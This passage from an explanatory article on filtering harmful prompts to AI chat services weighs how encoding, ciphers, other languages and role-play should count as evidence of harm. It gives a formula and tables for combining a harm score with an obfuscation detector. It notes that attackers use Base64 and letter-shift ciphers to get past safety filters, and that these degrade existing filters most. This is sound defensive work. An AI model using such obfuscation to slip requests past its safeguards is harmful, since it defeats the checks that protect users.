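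If attackers in the million-prompt example reduced their use of encoding from 60% to 5%, only 5 of the 1,005 encoded prompts would be harmful. A filter that blocked all encoded prompts would then block 200 harmless ones for each attack it stopped, even though harmless users had not changed their behavior.

### Different rules for different disguises

The case for penalizing a prompt's surface form is strongest for ciphers and weakest for natural languages. A single rule for all surface forms would treat a question in Urdu as the same evidence of harm as a private code agreed with the model.

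| Surface form | Harmless use | A reasonable rule |
|---|---|---|
| A private code for the answers | Games and lessons, probably rare | Block it if the safeguards can't follow the code |
| Base64 and other standard encodings | Programming and puzzles, with no measured rate | Decode the prompt if possible, and give the encoding some weight |
| Language | Everyday use by most of the world | Give it no weight |
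| Role-play and fiction | From under 1% to about half of use, depending on the service | Give it no weight unless the service has measured its own rates |
| Code and data formats | Routine for programmers | Give them no weight |

*HaloGuard 1.0* treats a prompt's language as neutral, so it translates both harmful and harmless prompts. Code formatting deserves similar treatment. Programming accounts for 4.2% of ChatGPT messages in the United Nations University summary and 7.6% of the Indian conversations in the four-country study, and software often produces JSON without the user choosing it.

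Whether a filter should count a prompt's language as evidence of harm is partly a question of fairness, so a measured likelihood ratio above 1 would not be enough to justify it. Someone whose Base64 recipe is refused can usually resend it in plain text, but someone who knows only Urdu can't switch to another language.

### Keeping two scores

A developer can use the evidence from encoding without teaching it to the harm filter. The developer trains the filter on matched data, detects obfuscation with a separate tool, and combines the results using rates from real traffic. If f is the harm score of a filter trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, then

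odds of harm = (harmful prompts / harmless prompts in traffic) × f/(1 − f) × (rate of the disguise among harmful prompts / rate among harmless prompts)

For an encoded prompt in the example, the first and last factors are 1/9,999 and 600, which multiply to about 0.06. The encoded cake recipe has a harm score of 0.02 after matched training, so its odds of being harmful are about 0.0012, a probability of 0.12%. An encoded request with a harm score of 0.99 has an 86% probability of being harmful. A plain request with the same score has only a 0.4% probability, because there are so many more harmless plain prompts, and some of them will look dangerous by chance.

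Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use a weighted sum of two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the fine-tuned filter, because both scores estimate the same thing. A separate obfuscation detector provides additional evidence, so its log-likelihood ratio is instead added at full weight.

The combination amounts to using a lower cutoff on the harm score for encoded prompts. Suppose that, for both encoded and plain text, a low cutoff catches 90% of harmful prompts and flags 1% of harmless ones, while a high cutoff catches 70% and flags 0.01%.

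| Rule | Attacks stopped, out of 100 | Harmless prompts blocked | Share of blocked prompts that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block everything encoded | 60 | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Low cutoff for all prompts | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| High cutoff for all prompts | 70 | 100 | 41% |
| Low cutoff for encoded prompts, high for plain ones | 82 | 110 | 43% |

The combined rule stops 12 more attacks than the high cutoff for everyone and blocks only 10 more harmless prompts. It still treats people unequally, since it is a hundred times more likely to block a harmless prompt that is encoded than one in plain text. But it lets through 990 of the 1,000 harmless encoded prompts that the crude rule would block.

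The calculation assumes that the harm score works as well on encoded text as on plain text, which is doubtful for existing filters. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 of them, and prompts in ciphers such as Base64 and letter shifts reduced their performance more than any other attack strategy did. If the filter can't read a prompt, the developer has only the 5.7% figure to use.

The formula also assumes the same likelihood ratio for every topic and harm score, so the developer may need separate ratios for topics such as weapons. The obfuscation detector has to be accurate as well. With the 0.8% error rate estimated for Zychlinski and Kainan's method, the combined rule would mistakenly apply the low cutoff to about 8,000 plain prompts and would block about 190 harmless prompts instead of 110.

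Finally, the developer has to know how common encoding is in real traffic. A service could check a random sample to estimate the rate among harmless prompts. The rate among harmful prompts is harder to estimate, because the attacks a filter catches may differ from those it misses. Attackers can also change their methods. If only 5% of them used encoding, the combined rule would stop about 71 attacks, barely more than the high cutoff alone. With separate scores, the developer could then adjust the ratio between the two rates without retraining the filter. A filter that had learned the old ratio from lopsided data would need retraining.

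A service could also use encoding to choose which prompts to check more closely, rather than which to block. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' probe already selects exchanges for a second check. In a month-long trial on real traffic, their system flagged 0.05% of exchanges for refusal, and roughly 110 exchanges got a second check for each one flagged. The 1,060 encoded prompts in the example are about 0.1% of the traffic, few enough that a service could send all of them to a model large enough to decode them.
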